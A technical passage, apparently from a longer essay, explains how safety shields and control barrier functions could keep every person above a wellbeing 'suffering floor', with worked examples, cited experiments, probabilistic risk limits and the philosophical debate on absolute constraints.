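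These shields required expertise in formal modelling, which kept them out of ordinary reinforcement learning projects. Pranger and Könighofer's software, TempestPy, lets users compute and apply a shield from a standard Python training script. They demonstrated it in MiniGridSafe, which extends the MiniGrid collection of grid worlds and generates the safety model automatically. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. It calculates an action's risk as the probability of an eventual violation if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards.

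In one environment, the agent crosses slippery ground beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping north or south, depending on the tile. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and one with no shield, averaging five runs of each. Both shielded agents earned high rewards early and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. An absolute floor would need a threshold of zero. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out that probabilistic shields are also difficult because a probability limit covers all possible sequences of events, while a shield observes only one.

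In the other environment, an adversary patrols the grid, and the threshold was zero. Over five runs, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding capture. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary, and the number of times it was captured rose steadily throughout training. Pranger and Könighofer present these results as learning curves, without totals. Their software builds the model from the environment, so the experiments do not test how a shield performs when its model is wrong.

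### Learning from a replaced action

When a post-shield replaces the learner's proposed action, the reward that follows results from the replacement. If the learner credits that reward to its own proposal, it misjudges what the proposal does. Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action that was carried out.

Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to train a learner when the shield replaces an unsafe action it proposed. The first penalises the proposed action, which teaches the learner to avoid such actions without anyone suffering the consequences. The second gives the proposed action the replacement's reward, so the learner never needs to learn that the proposed action was dangerous. In both cases the shield must stay on after training, because even a penalised learner's policy may include some unsafe actions.

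Experiments have produced different results on whether to penalize the learner when the shield intervenes. In Alshiekh and colleagues' larger grid world, the only agent to find the best route submitted a ranking of three actions and received no penalties. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey and benchmark, found that adding a penalty for each intervention worked best. When the shield replaced actions, training on the safe action alone, or on both the safe action and the learner's original choice, made results worse, probably because the replacements were often actions the learner's policy would rarely have chosen. The paper recommends training on the safe action only with off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions their own policy didn't choose.

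A suffering floor gives a further reason to use penalties. If the shield fails, a learner that has never had to avoid proposing dangerous actions will carry them out. A penalised learner will probably propose fewer of them, but penalties can't replace the shield's guarantee.

### From one patient to a hundred people

If each of 100 people can be at one of 10 wellbeing levels, there are 10^100 joint states, before counting trends or staff. Könighofer and colleagues put the reach of current methods at billions of states. Nine people already make a billion. Designers can shrink the problem in several ways, but each gives something up:

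| Method | States | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| One shield for everyone | 10^100 | Nothing, but nobody can compute it |
| Three wellbeing bands per person | 5 × 10^47 | Precision |
| Counting the people at each level | 4.3 × 10^12 | Differences between people |
| One shield per person | 1,000 | Actions that are safe only if coordinated |

Wide bands save too little, and they make the shield more cautious because it must treat everyone in a band as if they were at the bottom of it.

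Counting how many people are in each state, instead of tracking each person, works when people are nearly interchangeable. *Control Synthesis for Permutation-Symmetric High-Dimensional Systems With Counting Constraints* (2017) uses this method for large collections of almost identical systems. The method suits a suffering floor, which requires the number of people below m to be zero. But people differ in how they respond to care, and each type has to be counted separately. Splitting 100 patients into two types of 50 raises the number of possible counts from 4.3 × 10^12 to about 1.6 × 10^20.

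The 2017 method uses linear equations to describe how the counts change, instead of listing them all. It then uses integer programming to search for a repeating schedule that meets the limits forever. This can prove that the floor is achievable, but it finds one schedule rather than all permitted actions, so it doesn't provide minimal interference.

Computing a separate shield for each person takes far less time than computing one joint shield for everyone. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this on a line of cars that must keep a safe distance from one another. A joint shield for only three cars was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. When they shrank the model by using a much shorter maximum distance, the joint shield took 78 minutes and separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full problem, they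 computed one car's shield in 6.5 seconds and reused it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten. They observed no safety violations when evaluating the trained cars.

Separate shields, if they exist, still guarantee safety for the whole group. They may not exist, because each shield has to work whatever the other agents do. In the line of cars, for example, no driver can stop the car behind from crashing into them. Brorholt and colleagues solve this by building each car's shield on the assumption that the shield of the car behind will prevent such a crash. They arrange these assumptions in a fixed order to avoid circular reasoning, but the designer has to find suitable ones.

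Shared resources cause the same difficulty in healthcare. In the earlier example, A is at w = 1, B is at w = 2, and both have a trend of −1, so a single nurse can prevent a breach only by relieving A first. B's shield would let B's carer call the nurse immediately, and A would then fall below the floor. A's shield cannot prevent this, so A has no valid shield unless B's carer promises to wait one step.

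*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) builds agents' promises about their actions, called contracts, into the shields. In its simplest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. Without a contract, both shields must forbid 1, even if the best result needs one agent to choose it. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1's shield can let it choose 1.

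The method searches a limited set of promises and checks all the promises in a contract together before training, so the agents don't need to communicate afterwards. In three of the six test environments, no separate shields could enforce the safety rule without contracts. Where they could, adding contracts led to higher rewards. A contract for a suffering floor would also settle in advance who waits for scarce help, which creates a conflict only when not everyone can stay above the floor.

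### When the model is wrong

A shield prevents only the breaches that its model can represent. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a camera recognises an obstacle. Likewise, a shield will allow actions that leave a silent patient in agony if the wellbeing function scores the patient's state as tolerable.

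Errors about what can happen next are equally serious. Suppose a bad night lowers wellbeing by at most 1 in the model, but by as much as 2 in reality. The shield accepts someone at w = 10 with a trend of −3 and allows only full relief. Even with that relief, their wellbeing can fall to 5, then 1, then −2.

The first of these steps reveals the error, because the model allows a fall of at most 4 and the actual fall is 5. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield only has to work in worlds that fit the model, so their construction counts any departure from the model as a win for the system. The shield may then permit any action, including withdrawing care. When no action meets the risk threshold, TempestPy permits only the least risky ones. This is a better default for a suffering floor, since full relief could still prevent the breach if the following nights are mild. But it relies on risk estimates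 from the model that has just proved wrong, so the system should also alert a person.

Making the model more pessimistic reduces this danger but can leave the shield with no actions to permit. If the opponent could cancel the effect of full relief at every step, nobody with a falling trend would be in the winning region, and the shield could not guarantee that they would stay above the floor. The designer therefore has to decide which misfortunes to assume won't happen, and the guarantee can fail if one of them does.

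## How does a control barrier function hold a floor?

A shield with an accurate model intervenes only when the optimiser's next action would make a breach unavoidable. A control barrier function (CBF) intervenes earlier. It gives each state a number that works like a margin, and the smaller the margin, the more slowly the system may use it up. The modern form of the method comes from *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2017), which applies it to keeping a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead.

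### Nagumo's boundary condition

Let h(s) be a function of the state that is positive inside the set the system must not leave, zero on its boundary, and negative outside it. Control theorists usually treat time as continuous and write F(s, u) for the state's velocity, the rate at which each of its components changes under action u.

In 1942 the mathematician Mitio Nagumo found the exact condition for a system to stay in a set forever. Cohen, Molnar and Ames (2024), in *Safety-critical control for autonomous systems*, put it this way: at every point on the boundary, the velocity must point into the set or run along its edge. If the system can choose its actions, then at least one available action must achieve this in every boundary state:

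∇h(s) · F(s, u) ≥ 0 whenever h(s) = 0.

The gradient ∇h(s) describes how h responds to a small change in each component of the state, so its dot product with the state's rate of change is the rate at which h changes. Checking this rate at each boundary state is enough to show that the floor holds, without examining whole future trajectories.

In the continuous-time version of the earlier example of a declining person, wellbeing w changes at the rate v, and v changes at the rate u, which can be anything from −1 to 1. A braking car obeys the same equations. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) gives the resulting viability kernel, in which someone whose wellbeing is falling at rate k needs a wellbeing of at least k²/2. The natural barrier is therefore h = w − k²/2, which changes at the rate −k(1 − u). On the boundary, this rate is non-negative only if u = 1, so the person must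 get full relief.

The set w ≥ 0 fails Nagumo's test, because someone at w = 0 with a falling trend leaves it whatever the system does.

### The inequality and the quadratic program

Nagumo's condition restricts actions only on the boundary, so a system that obeyed nothing else could rush towards the limit and then have to react abruptly. Ames and colleagues' inequality applies throughout the set:

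∇h(s) · F(s, u) ≥ −α(h(s)).

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = h/2. The margin h may fall quickly when it is large, but its permitted rate of fall approaches zero as h does. At h = 0 the inequality becomes Nagumo's condition, so the state cannot cross the boundary. Some earlier methods required that h never fall anywhere in the set, which Ames and colleagues considered too restrictive. For a suffering floor, that rule would forbid any loss of margin, even for someone who is doing very well.

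A function h is a valid CBF if every state in the set has at least one available action that satisfies the inequality. The system can then correct the optimiser's proposed action u_opt as little as possible by solving this problem at each moment:

minimise ‖u − u_opt‖² over the available actions u, subject to ∇h(s) · F(s, u) ≥ −α(h(s)).

If the action enters F linearly and its limits are linear too, this is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. Ames and colleagues mention walking robots and scale-model cars that ran controllers of this type 200 to 1,000 times a second.

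Suppose a person is at w = 10 with v = −3, and α(h) = h/2. Then h is 5.5, and the inequality requires u to be at least 0.08. The program accepts a proposal of 0.5 from the optimiser, but replaces a proposal of −1 with 0.08. If v stays at −3, the minimum u rises to 0.83 at w = 5.5 and to full relief at w = 4.5, the edge of the kernel.

Ames and colleagues also put a performance goal in the program, such as a car's preferred cruising speed. The system can fall short of this goal, with a penalty, but it must always satisfy the safety inequality. A system with a suffering floor could treat total welfare as the goal it can fall short of to keep everyone above the floor.

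### Barriers for systems that act in steps

For a system that moves from state s to state s′ in one step, the usual condition is

h(s′) ≥ (1 − γ) h(s), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

Each step may use up at most a fraction γ of the margin. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) proves by recursion that after t steps, h is at least (1 − γ)^t times its starting value, so h never becomes negative. Checking only the boundary would not be enough here, because one step can jump from well inside the set to outside it.

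The barrier for the stepwise example is h = w − k(k + 1)/2 when the trend is −k, and h = w when the person is steady or improving. Someone at w = 10 with v = −3 has h = 4, and the three actions lead to these results:

| Action | Next wellbeing and trend | Next h | γ = 0.5 (needs 2 or more) | γ = 1 (needs 0 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = +1 | 7, −2 | 4 | allowed | allowed |
| u = 0 | 7, −3 | 1 | blocked | allowed |
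| u = −1 | 7, −4 | −3 | blocked | blocked |

With γ = 1, the barrier requires only that the next state be in the kernel, so it blocks exactly what a shield would block. With a smaller γ, it also blocks actions that are still safe but use up the margin too fast. For someone who is falling by k per step, full relief leaves h unchanged, an unchanged trend lowers h by k, and a worse trend lowers it by 2k + 1. Full relief therefore always satisfies the condition, which makes h a valid barrier for any γ.

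This h is the safety value from reachability analysis with its sign reversed. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that such a function is always a valid discrete-time barrier and covers the whole kernel. Anyone who can compute it can choose γ to get either a shield or a gentler filter.

### Slowing down or stopping at the edge

The difference matters most when the optimiser gains by withholding care. Suppose it proposes u = −1 at every step, and the filter always substitutes the nearest permitted action. A person who starts steady at w = 20 then has the following wellbeing:

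| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (shield) | 20 | 19 | 14 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| γ = 0.5 | 20 | 19 | 14 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| γ = 0.2 | 20 | 19 | 15 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

None of these people falls below the floor, but they depend on rescue to different degrees. Under the shield, the trend reaches −4, and the person then needs full relief four times in a row. If one dose is missed, a breach becomes unavoidable. With γ = 0.5, the trend never gets worse than −3, the three doses of full relief are spread out, and the system could miss any one of them and still prevent a breach.

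A barrier, like a shield, still lets the optimiser push people towards the floor. It only slows their descent. The small margins at the end of the table exist because this example has only three possible actions. With finely adjustable actions, wellbeing could get arbitrarily close to the floor.

A drawback of a small γ is that it forbids sharp but harmless dips in wellbeing, including some that a patient would choose. The operation described earlier takes the patient's wellbeing from 4 to 1 and then to 8. If the floor is 0, a shield would permit the operation because wellbeing never breaches the floor. But if care acts on wellbeing directly, so that h = w, a barrier with γ = 0.5 blocks it because the next value must be at least 2.

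Wang and colleagues describe the same trade-off in robotics. A filter that switches to a fallback only at the edge is the least restrictive in principle, but it can make a machine jerk back and forth if the main controller keeps pushing towards the edge. *Safety with Agency* (2025) compared a CBF-based filter with one that takes over at the last possible moment, in an in-person study of AI-assisted car racing with 83 participants. The CBF-based filter gave drivers a greater sense of agency, more comfort and more satisfaction, and was at least as robust. The filters corrected the drivers' own actions, so the result is more relevant to a nurse who works with such a system than to the patient it protects.

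### When actions affect only the trend

The current action doesn't affect wellbeing at the next step, so the simpler barrier h = w, which doesn't require calculating the kernel, has the same fault as a one-step check for every choice of γ.

Control theorists describe the problem by relative degree, the number of times one must differentiate h before the action appears. The derivative of w is v, and u appears only in the derivative of v, so w has relative degree two. Xiao and Belta (2019) give the distance between two cars as another example in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*.

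Their remedy, the high-order CBF, builds a chain of functions. It starts with ψ₀ = h and then defines

ψ₁ = (rate of change of ψ₀) + α₁(ψ₀),

and continues in the same way until the action appears in the rate of change. The system then enforces a barrier inequality on the last function in the chain. If every function in the chain starts non-negative and some available action always satisfies that inequality, they all stay non-negative, including h.

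In the stepwise example, the corresponding function is ψ₁ = v + γw. Keeping ψ₁ non-negative means nobody may lose more than a fraction γ of their wellbeing per step. This rule does not depend on how much relief is available. With γ = 0.5, it allows someone to be at w = 20 with v = −10, but even with full relief that person's wellbeing falls to 10, 1 and then −7. With γ = 0.1, the system can keep to the rule as long as it also prevents declines steeper than 10 per step. But someone with a trend of −3 then needs a wellbeing of 30, when 6 would be enough.

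Kim describes a basic trade-off in choosing α. A steep α lets the system approach the limit fast but may later require more than the system can do, while a shallow one is easier to satisfy but rules out many safe actions. Wang and colleagues found the first problem with a simulated car on a race track. Their high-order barrier did not account for the limits on acceleration and turning, so it allowed many states from which the car could not stay on the track.

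Changing α cannot help someone who is already outside the kernel. *On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) simulates an object moving towards a wall under a high-order barrier. When no available action satisfies the inequality, doubling the barrier's rate parameter makes it satisfiable again for a while. The object still crosses the wall, as it does when it brakes fully from the start. A barrier that subtracts the braking distance, like h = w − k²/2, excludes such starting states.

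### Why valid barriers are hard to find

If actions could be arbitrarily strong, finding a barrier would be much easier. Cohen and colleagues explain that one would then need to check only the states where the action doesn't affect the rate of change of h. In any other state, a strong enough action would satisfy the inequality. But painkillers have maximum doses and wards have a fixed number of nurses, so someone has to check in every state that the strongest available action is strong enough to satisfy the inequality.

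In 2017, Ames and colleagues called designing barriers under such limits an open question for relative degrees above one. Wang and colleagues write that there is still no universal recipe. The most accurate general method computes the kernel on a grid, but it normally handles only about six state variables. Each person in the example has two, wellbeing and its trend, so six variables cover three people. Neural networks can learn barriers for larger systems, but proving that a learned barrier is valid remains difficult.

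Kim argues that many papers with safety guarantees skip this step. They choose a plausible function, which Kim calls a candidate, and assume that it is a valid CBF. The theorem then shows only that the system is safe if a safe controller exists. Some of the supporting experiments use robots that would be safe if they stood still, so their success is little evidence of safety for systems with momentum. Patients whose pain worsens without treatment are more like the systems with momentum, because doing nothing does not keep them above the floor.

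A quadratic program needs only one inequality per person, so 100 patients add 100 inequalities, whereas a joint shield would have to cover an enormous number of states. But validity is even harder to ensure for a group, because the inequalities may conflict even when each person's barrier is valid alone. For example, one nurse cannot give two people full relief at the same time. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (Safari and Hoagg, 2026) therefore counts a set of barriers as valid only if, in every state that all of them allow, a single action can satisfy all their inequalities.

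### Keeping a rescue in reserve

Backup CBFs remove the need to find a formula for h. The designer supplies a small set of states known to be safe, called the backup set, and a fallback policy that can keep the system there. At each moment the system simulates the fallback from the current state and takes h to be the smallest margin along the simulated path, including how far inside the backup set the path ends. If h is non-negative, the fallback would keep anyone from falling below the floor, and the optimiser may take any action that keeps h non-negative.

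In the stepwise example, the backup set could be everyone at or above the floor whose wellbeing is not falling, with full relief as the fallback. The lowest wellbeing on the simulated path is then w − k(k + 1)/2, which is the barrier derived earlier. If the fallback instead gives relief only at every other step, starting now, a person needs a wellbeing of k², which is 9 instead of 6 for a trend of −3 and 100 instead of 55 for a trend of −10.

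The protection a backup barrier gives depends on its fallback. Safari and Hoagg criticise existing versions because a fixed fallback often protects a much smaller set of states than the best policy could. A fallback may also be hard to find. Many robots can stop and wait, but a patient has no equivalent unless some treatment reliably holds their suffering down for as long as necessary.

Safari and Hoagg's predicted-flow CBFs replace the fixed fallback with a plan the system keeps revising. The predicted path must stay in the safe set throughout the planning period and end in the backup set. A single optimisation chooses the current action and updates the plan, and it can also shift the start of the prediction window. This freedom guarantees that a solution always exists, provided the designer knows a backup set and the system starts with an acceptable plan. The plan also accounts for later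 performance, whereas an ordinary CBF uses only the current state and may need a sharp correction later.

In 100 trials with a ground robot crossing a space full of obstacles, the method had no safety violations, reached the goal more often than three other methods, and needed the least computing time.

Planning would help in the earlier case where a single nurse can keep both A and B above the floor only by relieving A first. A planner could find that order, but a fixed fallback that always relieves B first would reject the state. However, Safari and Hoagg's guarantee relies on continuously adjustable actions, and sending one nurse to one of two patients is an either-or choice, which would need a different kind of optimisation.

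### A larger h does not mean a safer person

Although h works like a margin, it is a mistake to use it to rank people, for instance by sending help to whoever has the lowest value. A theorem that Lin and colleagues published in September 2026 shows why. For any valid CBF in continuous time and any finite number of states inside its set, away from the boundary, one can give h any positive values and any gradients at those states and still have a valid CBF for the same set.

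The proof multiplies h by a positive function that equals 1 near the boundary. This preserves the sign of h everywhere, so the set stays the same. A steeper α then compensates for any change in the inequality inside the set. In the continuous example, the barrier's value is 5.5 for someone at w = 10 with v = −3 and 20 for someone steady at w = 20. Another valid barrier for the same floor could have values of 100 and 1 for these two people.

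The values of h affect which actions the system permits. Suppose a designer replaces the stepwise h with its square root wherever h is positive. The kernel is unchanged, but at w = 10 and v = −3 the value is now 2 instead of 4. Leaving the trend alone gives 1, exactly half, so γ = 0.5 now permits this action, which it blocked before. A regulator who required γ = 0.5 without specifying h would therefore leave the designer much of the choice over which actions are permitted.

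Lin and colleagues draw a related conclusion about reinforcement learning. If a designer adds a reward that grows with h, the system may receive more reward in a state closer to the boundary than in one farther away. Adding the rate of change of h to the reward doesn't solve this, because that rate also depends on which barrier the designer chose.

The worst future wellbeing under the best policy has a fixed meaning because of how it is defined, not because it is a valid barrier. Lin and colleagues suggest two other measures that don't depend on the choice of h. Distance to the boundary is simple but ignores how fast someone is declining and what help is available. Their own measure, the invariance authority demand, is the share of its full capacity that the system needs to keep the state from crossing the boundary.

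In the continuous example, the demand at the edge of the kernel is 1 for anyone who is falling, because holding the floor there takes full relief. If the system instead kept everyone at w ≥ k², twice the minimum, the demand would be 0.5, and the system could hold the floor even if half of the relief were unavailable, for instance during a staff shortage. The measure applies only at the boundary, so a designer can use it to find how much spare capacity a protected set requires, but not to rank two patients who are both well inside that set.

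## Can a floor be absolute when outcomes are uncertain?

A shield can guarantee a floor only while some action has no chance of leading to a breach. Such an action rarely exists in patient care. Any patient might have a stroke tonight whatever the staff do, so a shield that allows no risk of a breach would block every action, including doing nothing.

The obvious remedy is to permit a small risk, but small risks add up. If the chance of a breach at each step is p, whatever happened before, the chance of at least one breach in t steps is

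1 − (1 − p)^t.

Suppose each step independently has a probability p of putting someone below the floor. With p = 0.001, the chance of at least one breach over 1,000 steps is about 63%. Keeping that chance to 1% requires a p of about 0.00001. If the system runs forever, any fixed p above zero makes an eventual breach certain.

### Whose risk, and over how long?

A limit on risk can apply to one step or the whole future, and to each person separately or everyone together. The table shows the worst case that each of four such limits permits for 100 people over 1,000 steps.

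| Limit on the chance of a breach | Highest risk for one person | Highest risk that someone suffers a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% per step for each person | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% per step for the whole group | 63% | 63% |
| 1% over all steps for each person | 1% | 100% |
| 1% over all steps for the whole group | 1% | 1% |

The 100% in the third row arises if the system picks one of the 100 people at random and leaves that person in agony. Each person's risk is then 1%, but a breach is certain. A limit on risk for the whole group rules this out, but it becomes very strict as the group grows. With a million people, a total risk of 1% leaves each person an average risk of one in 100 million.

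Limits over the whole future also stop constraining anything after the first breach. They cap the chance that a breach ever happens, and once one has happened, that chance can't rise. Since people can recover, protecting them would need a limit that restarts after each breach.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed number of steps instead. Its counterpart to the viability kernel is a set of states from which some policy keeps the system inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The system can renew this guarantee after each N-step period, but the risk accumulates, so with ε = 0.01 the chance of a failure over ten periods can reach 9.6%.

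### δ-shields

The δ-shield is a widely used way to permit some risk. It compares each action with the safest one available. Let r(a) be the chance of an eventual breach if the system takes action a and then behaves as safely as possible, and let r_min be the lowest such chance. The shield permits a if

δ · r(a) ≤ r_min.

With δ = 0.5, the shield permits any action that is at most twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action has no risk, the shield permits only riskless actions, however small δ is. An additive version avoids this by permitting any action whose risk exceeds that of the safest by no more than a fixed amount.

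Neither version keeps the total risk below a chosen level. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* shows this with a small abstract example, which can be retold as three nights on a ward. On each of the first two nights, the system can keep a nurse with a patient, which is safe, or send the nurse elsewhere, which carries a 10% risk of a breach. The third night carries a 10% risk whatever the system does. The limit on the total risk over the three nights is 20%.

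| First night | Second night | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | 10% |
| Send | Keep | 19% |
| Keep | Send | 19% |
| Send | Send | 27.1% |

On each of the first two nights, the risk from then on is 19% if the nurse is sent away and 10% if the nurse stays. Sending the nurse away is less than twice as risky, so a δ-shield with δ = 0.5 permits it both times, and the total risk exceeds the limit. The shield counts only future risk from the present state, not risk the patient has already survived.

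### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

A shield with a record of the first night could solve this problem by permitting the second absence only if the nurse had stayed the night before. But a second example in the same paper shows that memory is not always enough. Suppose exactly one of two patients, A or B, will have a crisis tonight, each with probability 0.5. Helping prevents a breach, and ignoring the crisis makes one certain. The limit on the chance of a breach is 0.5.

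A policy that would ignore A but help B meets the limit, and so does one that would help A but ignore B. A policy that would ignore whichever patient has the crisis always causes a breach. Suppose A has the crisis and the optimiser proposes to ignore A. The shield receives this proposal and the history so far, but not what the optimiser would have done for B. If it blocks the proposal, it interferes with the safe policy that ignores only A. If it permits the proposal, it must block the corresponding one for B, which interferes with the safe policy that ignores only B.

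The paper proves that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is some problem in which no shield can make every policy safe while leaving every safe policy unchanged. At a limit of exactly 0 this conflict disappears, so a classical shield can do both.

### Three ways to spend a risk allowance

The paper proposes three kinds of shield that each give up part of the ideal.

An optimistic shield never blocks a safe policy, but it can't guarantee the limit, because its calculation assumes that the system would have made the safest choice in every situation that didn't occur. The shield starts with an allowance equal to the limit minus the lowest achievable risk, which is 10 percentage points in the three-night example. Each risky choice uses up the risk it adds, multiplied by the probability of reaching that point. Sending the nurse away on the first night uses 9 points. Doing so again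 would use another 8.1, so the shield blocks it. With patients A and B, ignoring A uses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is the whole allowance, and ignoring B uses the same. Only one crisis occurs, so the shield never counts both. It therefore lets the system ignore whichever patient has the crisis, and a breach becomes certain.

A pessimistic shield assumes the riskiest choices everywhere else and permits a risk only after enough safe behaviour. It keeps the nurse in place on the first night, which lowers the worst possible total to 19%, so the shield permits an absence on the second night. It never lets the system ignore A or B. This shield guarantees the limit but blocks many harmless policies.

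Saturated shields also guarantee the limit, and allowing any further policy would break it. There are usually many such shields. For A and B, one lets the system ignore A but never B, and another does the reverse. A third kind lets it ignore A with probability up to q and B with probability up to 1 − q. The limit on total risk doesn't determine which one to use, so whoever picks the shield also decides which patient bears the risk.

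To approach a saturated shield in practice, the paper starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then goes through a log of past choices and adds each one that keeps the worst-case total within the limit. The order matters because early additions leave less room for later ones. A designer can also build the shield online from the choices the agent proposes, but must wait until a run ends before adding any, because a shield that updated mid-run would let the agent ignore whichever patient happened to have the crisis.

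The experiments used three grid environments and a power-management problem. The table gives results for agents that pursue reward and ignore safety. Each cell shows the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted and the resulting risk of failure.

| Environment | Limit | Risk without a shield | Classical shield | Additive δ-shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
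| Corridor | 10% | 12.5% | 2.0%, no risk | 2.0%, no risk | 20.2%, risk 10.0% |
| Power management | 5% | 47.9% | 77.1%, no risk | 100%, risk 47.9% | 84.8%, risk 5.0% |
| Small drone grid | 20% | 24.0% | 20.7%, no risk | 100%, risk 24.0% | 65.6%, risk 20.0% |
| Large drone grid | 20% | 91.2% | 16.0%, no risk | 91.5%, risk 13.9% | 74.3%, risk 20.0% |

In three of these four cases, the δ-shield was either as strict as the classical shield or had no effect. The pessimistic shield was about as strict as the classical one, and the optimistic shield did no better than the δ-shield. The shields built from logs kept risk within every limit, but here they also let it reach the limit each time. Someone who sets a 5% limit for a reward-seeking system should therefore expect people to bear a 5% risk.

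All four environments had a policy with no risk, so the classical shield always had useful actions to permit. Where every action is risky, the shield's natural extension permits only the safest ones.

### Learning the probabilities

These calculations assume that the designer knows the probabilities, but real data give only estimates. Suppose an action has led to no breach in 1,000 independent trials. A standard 95% confidence interval for its risk, the Clopper–Pearson interval, then runs from 0 to about 0.37%. This supports a limit of 0.5% but not one of 0.1%. Supporting a limit of 0.1% would take almost 3,700 trials without a breach, and no number of trials can support a limit of zero.

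Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use samples from a simulator to calculate such an interval for every relevant transition before the agent starts to learn. Their shield then uses the worst probabilities the intervals allow, so every policy it permits stays within the risk limit if all the intervals contain the true values. In the experiments, the overall confidence that all of them did was 95%.

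They also prove that, for a known set of possible probabilities, their shield can leave every safe policy available. This does not contradict the result about patients A and B, because their shield receives more information. The agent has a "violation budget", the risk it may still run, and must divide it among the possible next states before it learns which one will occur. To ignore A but help B, it must assign a budget of 1 to A's crisis and 0 to B's, which averages 0.5. The shield then enforces this division. For a suffering floor, these budgets would also record whose risk the system had accepted in advance.

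Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shields on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and *Pacman*, with 10 to 20,000 samples per action in each state. Their shields met the required safety level, while shields built on single best estimates often missed it when samples were few. However, their shields earned lower reward at small sample sizes, and in a slippery version of *Pacman* the smallest samples were too small to build a robust shield. Each safety check used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, and could have missed a small breach of that level, so the evidence for the guarantee is the proof.

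A hospital would find the proof's conditions hard to meet. The designer must know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability of any possible transition. Without that knowledge, no amount of data can rule out an outcome that nobody has seen. The transition probabilities must also stay the same, so a new drug or a different mix of patients could invalidate the intervals.

Brorholt and colleagues' adaptive shield learns while the agent acts. It starts with a list of possible transitions but not their probabilities, estimates those by counting what happens, and is recalculated every 1,000 episodes. Only one of the three estimation methods they tried provides a guarantee from finite data, and their default is a different one that needs less data. The agent also ignores the shield and acts randomly in 5% of steps, because a cautious shield can otherwise prevent it from ever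 discovering that an unfamiliar action is safe. That rate of unshielded random actions would be unacceptable in patient care.

In the gravity environment, the policies agents learned without a shield failed in 99.2% of episodes, compared with about 4% with the adaptive shield. A shield that knew the true probabilities was about as safe and earned more than twice the reward, so not knowing them mainly reduced the reward. But in an aircraft task, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe, even though the shield's limit was 5%. The shield doesn't account for past risk, and when no action meets the limit, it permits the actions closest in risk to the safest one. In most episodes of this task, there were times when no action met the limit.

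Hashimoto and colleagues' method has a similar conflict between learning and certainty. Its confidence guarantee requires a separate, independent dataset for each stage of the backward calculation. If the system reuses data to keep updating its shield, the guarantee no longer holds without a further proof. For now, a designer who wants a guarantee for people has to learn the probabilities beforehand and accept a shield that doesn't adapt.

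### Absolute constraints in ethics

Moral philosophers debate a similar question about absolute prohibitions. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, consider a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill several people. Shooting the skier would save them, but nobody knows whether the skier is doing it on purpose. If it is absolutely wrong to kill someone who poses a threat by accident, an absolutist must say how likely an accident has to be before shooting becomes wrong.

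Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to every view on which one consideration outweighs any amount of another. A suffering floor that no gain in welfare can override is such a view. Huemer considers three answers. Zero tolerance forbids any act with any chance of violating the constraint, which rules out almost every act. Applying the constraint only when a violation is certain makes it useless, because almost nothing is certain. The third answer sets a threshold probability of violation, above which no benefit can justify the risk.

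Thresholds produce a paradox. Suppose an act is forbidden if its chance of killing an innocent person is above 5%, and there are two skiers on separate slopes, each with a 4% chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is permissible, whatever happens to the other. But shooting both is forbidden, because it carries a 7.8% chance of killing an innocent person. Huemer thinks this violates the plausible principle that two independently acceptable acts should be acceptable together. Courts have the same difficulty on a larger scale. If it is always wrong to knowingly punish the innocent, it also seems wrong to run a system of trials that is certain to do so eventually.

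The paradox and the shield theorem both arise because a limit on total risk doesn't divide neatly into separate verdicts on individual acts. In Huemer's case, both acts take place, one after the other, so an agent who keeps count can stop before the second. A δ-shield fails in the same way on the three-night ward, and adding memory fixes it. But in the theorem's example, only one of the two crises occurs, so even perfect memory of the past doesn't help. The theorem also concerns only what a monitor can enforce, not what is permissible.

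### Replies in defence of absolute constraints

One reply applies the threshold to sequences of acts, as a shield with a risk allowance does. Huemer answers that the threshold then becomes unworkable when there are many acts. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, the combined risk from millions of trials would exceed it. If each juror counts only the risks they have personally imposed, the standard of proof depends on who sits on the jury. A care system with one allowance for everyone would be similarly arbitrary, because the risks it took with last month's patients would determine which treatments today's patients could have.

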